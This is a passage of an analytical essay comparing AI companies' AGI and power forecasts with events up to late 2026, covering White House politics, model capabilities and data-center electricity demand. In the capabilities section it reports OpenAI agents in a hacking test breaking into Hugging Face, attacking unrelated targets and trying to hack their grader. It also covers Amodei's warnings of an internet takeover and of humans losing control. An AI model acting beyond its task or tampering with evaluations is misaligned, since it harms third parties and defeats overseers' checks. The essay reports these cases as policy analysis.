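Some critics believe AI companies talk about AGI to attract investment. Marcus described scenarios like *AI 2027* as practically marketing materials for OpenAI and Anthropic, which he said want people to believe AGI is imminent so they can raise enormous amounts of money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in its June 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the promise of AGI makes huge investments look unavoidable and distracts from the harm AI already does.

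The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), one of the think tanks that had asked for special data-center zones, published a milder version of this view in *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025). The article approved of the plan's omission of AGI, which it called an arbitrary term without a clear definition. It argued that alarming forecasts bring the AI companies more users, data and revenue.

These critics thought AGI talk won the companies money and favors, while Sacks, at the White House, thought it was meant to bring about regulation. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of scaring the government into writing rules that would hurt smaller competitors. In November he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few billionaires, Fortune (2025) reported. By January 2026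 he was warning that pessimism could cost America the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such claims inaccurate. He pointed out that Anthropic had praised the Action Plan and supported Trump's efforts to expand the energy supply. He also noted that the California safety law Anthropic had backed exempted smaller companies, which is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush them.

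Anthropic's submission also counts against the simplest form of the marketing theory. A company that invented a forecast only to get cheap electricity would have had no reason to say that it should be required to test its models if they proved dangerous. But Anthropic could believe its forecast and still benefit from it, and it stood to benefit from 50 GW.

Invoking AGI seems to have been a poor way to win infrastructure favors. OpenAI hardly used the term in its requests for power, and two of the officials who helped grant faster permits thought the idea of imminent AGI was nonsense. Marcus's claim about investors is more plausible, because an investor who expects AGI soon has a reason to pay for data centers that current revenue can't justify.

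### From "doomers" to "Super Intelligence"

The official tone changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Officials also discussed formal government reviews of new models before release, an idea they had mocked when Biden was president.

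At the same time, the administration was defending in court its attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Some officials were trying to phase out Anthropic's models while others were trying to get them into more agencies. Officials had changed their minds about AI because of what a model could already do, which is much easier to believe than a forecast, and not because they trusted Anthropic.

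Two of the most prominent skeptics also left their posts. Sacks had stepped down as AI czar by May, although he continued to advise the president, and The Jerusalem Post reported that Krishnan would leave at the end of June.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Agencies were to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. The same day, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight that the companies agreed to set up:

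- internal controls on what models can do, including cyberattacks and biological weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent board members.

The accord isn't legally enforceable. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

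Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, but Trump applied the term to all AI, including existing software such as programs that sort email. His use of the new name therefore doesn't imply a date for more capable AI or show that he had adopted the companies' view of the future. He also dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

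Power policy stayed the same after the renaming. None of the accord's four layers concerns electricity or permits. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports in its headline that Trump still backed more data centers, as he had since 2025. In July 2026 he had said of them, "You can't fight it. You have to go with it," according to Cowan. FERC had issued its orders to the grid operators three months before the renaming.

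On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead. His announcement, in AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), names four leaders, none of whom runs an energy agency: the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. Clayton gave the familiar reason for hurrying: "The risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). The group has 120 days, until around early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role.

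## The forecasts compared with events up to late 2026

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force shortly before the period in which Anthropic had predicted powerful AI would arrive, late 2026 or early 2027. AI has improved much faster than Krishnan expected in August 2025, when he dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. But no system is known to have all four properties in Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, partly because some of them are hard to test.

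Data centers have also grown quickly, but the largest one running in September 2026 had less than half the power Anthropic wanted for a single training run in 2027.

### Nobel-level ability

The first property is intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Anthropic's examples were biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. No Nobel Prize is named for any of these fields, so it isn't obvious whom to compare a model with.

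AI has come closest to the forecasts in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto considers the solution the best evidence that two American companies now dominate the frontier. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them include proofs that a computer can check, which is very strong evidence that those results are correct. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

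Research also takes judgment, and the evidence that AI has it is weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, but they are a reason to doubt that a model able to prove hard theorems can also tell when an experiment has answered a question. AI may have reached the first property in parts of mathematics, but no one has shown that it has done so in most disciplines.

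### Computers and laboratories

AI now comes close to the second property, the ability to use every interface available to a person working at a computer. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes how they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work. This alarming behavior also showed that the agents could find their way around unfamiliar systems on their own. Establishing whether AI can use *every* interface is harder, because someone would first have to list them all.

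The fourth property is control of physical equipment through digital connections, but Anthropic didn't say whether this means only sending instructions to equipment or running a laboratory well, which is much harder. A model that writes code can send instructions to any robot or laboratory instrument that accepts them, so by the easier standard AI had the property before Anthropic wrote its definition.

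### Working alone for days

The third property, working alone for hours, days or even weeks, is the easiest to measure. The research group METR estimates each model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that Anthropic cited in March 2025 as a sign of progress, had a time horizon of about an hour. A year later, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days.

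METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so it can't yet say whether models can do a week's work. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimate that time horizons double about every four months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week takes

4 months × log₂(40 ÷ 16) ≈ 5 months.

Models may have been able to complete half of all week-long tasks by about September 2026, but this is only an extrapolation. Most jobs would require a higher success rate.

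The companies' own measurements are about AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". The intern can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

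They could still qualify, because Anthropic's definition allows powerful AI to seek "clarification and feedback when needed", as a good employee would. That covers a model that stops to ask a sensible question, but not one that goes wrong until somebody notices. OpenAI's figure doesn't distinguish between these cases. The third property is therefore partly met, and the least certain part is whether models can work alone for weeks.

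### What the companies now say about dates

Anthropic hasn't clearly withdrawn its forecast, but Amodei has talked about later dates. In January 2026, according to Semafor, he argued that powerful AI could be two years away, which would mean early 2028. The next month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that AI had improved about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two, which is a large margin for a forecast made less than two years ahead.

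Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if AGI was imminent. Amodei answered that a company that bet everything on a "country of geniuses" arriving in mid-2027 could go bankrupt if it came in mid-2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. He said that if a company bought $1 trillion of computing power starting at the end of 2027 and its revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it.

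So Amodei wouldn't risk his company on the date that Anthropic had given the government. That is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a company that buys too much computing power can go bankrupt within a year, whereas a country that builds too many power plants will usually find a use for them eventually. Until then, its electricity customers may have to pay for them.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. He hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", so he evidently thought they hadn't reached those levels yet. OpenAI still gives no date for AGI. The closest equivalent is its target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

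If "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" includes all of 2027, the period forecast in Anthropic's submission does not end for another year. The more confident blog post expected powerful AI by early 2027, which is only a few months away.

### The largest data centers

| Forecast or request | Size | Closest available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one training run in 2027 | 2 GW | 0.95 GW, the largest site running in September 2026 |
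| Anthropic, one training run in 2028 | 5 GW | The same site |
| Anthropic, US capacity for AI by 2028 | 50 GW | 5 GW in August 2025 |
| OpenAI, new US generating capacity each year | 100 GW | 53 GW in 2025 |

The largest site is Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI. Epoch AI put it at about 946 MW. If the largest sites continue to double every ten months, as they have recently, the time to reach 5 GW is

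10 months × log₂(5 ÷ 0.946) ≈ 24 months.

On that trend, the biggest site would pass 2 GW around August 2027 and 5 GW around September 2028, very close to Anthropic's schedule. Outside forecasters had expected slower growth. EPRI and Epoch AI had forecast that single training runs would draw 1 to 2 GW in 2028, and Colossus 2 was already near the bottom of that range.

A site's capacity is only an upper limit on the power a training run there can draw. The owner may train several models at once, or use much of the site to serve customers. Anthropic's forecast was for single training runs, and developers rarely say how much power those draw.

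EPRI and Epoch AI expected power to grow at least as fast as before, because developers can't keep making training runs much longer. They assumed that computation would grow by a factor of 4.2 a year, the energy efficiency of hardware by 33–52% and the length of runs by only 10–20%. The power for one run would then grow each year by a factor of between

4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20) ≈ 2.3 and 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9.

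The lower figure is the same as doubling every ten months.

Developers also may not need a 5 GW data center for a 5 GW training run. EPRI notes that they have already synchronized training between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. Five 1 GW sites would be much easier to connect than one 5 GW site, although they might still draw on the same regional grid. This weakens Anthropic's case for compelling utilities to connect a few giant sites.

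Several planned sites are about the size forecast for 2027. EPRI lists a Meta campus in Louisiana of more than 2 GW and notes that some training clusters under development have target sizes of 1 to 5 GW. The federal sites won't help meet the 2027 forecast, since even the 1.8 GW project at Paducah isn't due until 2031.

### Fifty gigawatts for AI

EPRI and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that AI data centers in the United States had a capacity of 5 GW and could exceed 50 GW by 2030. They measured peak demand, including cooling and other equipment. If growth were steady, their forecast would put the country at roughly 20 to 30 GW at the end of 2028, about half of what Anthropic said it would need by then.

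Anthropic has since greatly expanded its plans. *AI: Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) puts the company's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. The 2026 figure matches EPRI's estimate for the whole American AI industry the year before. The comparison is rough because some of Anthropic's data centers are abroad and the two sources may treat cooling differently. Even so, the national total must be well above 5 GW by now.

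Anthropic's July 2025 calculation implied that each leading developer would need about 10 GW in 2028, half for training and half for inference. Anthropic now plans for about 15 GW. If three competitors expanded to the same size, the four companies would need about 60 GW. OpenAI's ambitions are larger than Anthropic's. The Decoder reports that OpenAI announced partnerships for more than 30 GW in 2025, though much about those deals remains unclear.

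Demand for 50 GW in 2028 therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2025, but the supply is much less certain. By October 2026 Anthropic had contracts for 15 GW, of which only 5.9 to 9.6 GW was for specific sites, according to the Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). The rest still needs sites, and by Anthropic's own construction estimate, a site needs its permits by mid-2027 at the latest to open by the end of 2028.

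Anthropic's accounts also cast doubt on one step in its calculation, that inference would need at least as much power as training. In the first half of 2026 the company spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use. If training takes 66% of the total, then 20 to 25 GW for training implies a total of

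20 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 30 GW to 25 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 38 GW,

well short of 50. This isn't a clean test, because the 66% includes employees using Claude, which is inference, and because it measures money instead of electricity. Anthropic also said that customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so inference might have taken a larger share if there had been enough for everyone.

### A hundred gigawatts a year

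OpenAI's national target is the furthest from what has happened. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) counted about 53 GW of new generating capacity in 2025, only slightly more than the 51 GW that Lehane gave for 2024.

Developers planned a big increase for 2026, to about 86 GW, but they don't usually finish everything on time. At the start of 2025 they planned 63 GW for that year, and they completed 84% of it. The same share of 86 GW would be about 72 GW, a large increase but still more than a quarter below the target.

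About half of the capacity planned for 2026 is solar and more than a quarter is batteries. The AI Action Plan favors other sources, but solar and batteries are quick to build. This suggests that when power is needed soon, developers give more weight to construction time than to the White House's preferences.

The plans for later years are mostly for gas. The Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of proposed gas plants that would supply data centers directly, and another 200 GW of new fossil-fuel plants for the grid. Together these equal almost four years of additions at OpenAI's target rate. But developers can propose a gas plant without having bought a turbine for it.

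### Permits, equipment and chips

The companies mainly asked for faster permits, but permits are only one possible cause of delay. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its public share offering that permits, legal challenges and supply chain problems could all delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. It also warned of possible shortages of chips and data-center equipment. A project can be waiting for all of these at once, so speeding up one of them may save no time.

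Permit requirements didn't prevent the growth of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have bought its capacity for the second quarter of 2026 between October 2024 and June 2025, before President Trump's permitting order and its own report on permitting. But the industry may have used the easiest sites first, in which case permits will matter more for the next ones.

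Some of that capacity came from data centers that other companies had already built. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from xAI in deals worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Renting a finished data center avoids the wait for permits but doesn't add to the country's total computing power.

Turbines seem to be a harder problem. Anthropic has bought commitments for 1.7 GW of heavy-duty gas generators for $3.4 billion, or about $2 million per megawatt. AI companies normally leave this to the power plant's owner, so the purchase suggests that Anthropic didn't trust others to get the equipment in time. The Better Data Center Project found that about 80% of the planned on-site gas capacity for Anthropic's data centers consists of engines and simple-cycle turbines. These waste the heat in their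 exhaust, which a modern combined-cycle plant uses to generate more electricity. Developers may accept the higher fuel bill because the simpler machines are quicker to install.

The Better Data Center Project estimates that gas will provide about 87% of the power for Anthropic's American sites in 2028, and coal 11%, although only solar farms would have been ready in time on the company's 2025 schedule. The estimate assumes that existing gas and coal plants will run more to meet the new demand, so the data centers may not buy electricity directly from them.

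Faster permits also do nothing about the shortages of transformers and electricians that both companies described in 2025.

Chips may be the tightest limit. When Patel asked about buying more computing power, Amodei first answered that the world couldn't produce enough to match an aggressive forecast. The prospectus similarly states that demand will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Power still matters because computing capacity needs electricity as well as chips.

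### Slower development and the same power requests

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He worried that AI's growing role in building new AI could outpace people's ability to control it. He also worried that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months if it became more capable without behaving better.

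Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day. He said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at the company in recent weeks, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, and promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

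In November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation. It proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised. He adds that Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain China. None of these proposals concerns the electricity supply.

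Neither company is known to have reduced its power request when it endorsed slower development. The clearest change was unrelated to pacing and came seven months earlier, in February 2026, when Anthropic repeated that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW, but "over the next several years" instead of by 2028. Energy Digital's *The AI Energy Reckoning* shows that Anthropic continued to support permitting reform and faster grid connections in the same statement.

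A person can want both slower AI progress and more electricity. Amodei thinks the United States can take more care because it is ahead of China, and computing power is a large part of that lead. Safety research also uses computing power. Running today's models for customers will take electricity too, even if better models arrive later.

But slower progress should at least change the dates. If pacing delays the most demanding training runs by one or two years, the 5 GW run moves from 2028 to 2029 or 2030, and the deadline for permits moves from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. Grid reforms that were too late for the original date might then be in time. A company that asked the government to hurry because of a training run in 2028 should say whether it still plans to do the run that year.

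Anthropic's spending hasn't slowed. In October, six weeks after the first essay, banks and an investment firm agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. According to a Reuters report on an earlier version of the prospectus, carried by CNA, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and about 80% of that (roughly $414 billion) was impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use. The xAI deals are a partial exception, since Anthropic can mostly cancel them with 90 days' notice.

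Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to afford them, which is the kind of risk Amodei warned about in February. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) argues that such contracts make restraint harder, because a slowdown could disrupt lenders' repayment plans as well as AI researchers' work.

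But the contracts don't force Anthropic to train more powerful models. As long as customers want more computing than the company can supply, it could train more slowly and use the same data centers to run the models it already has.
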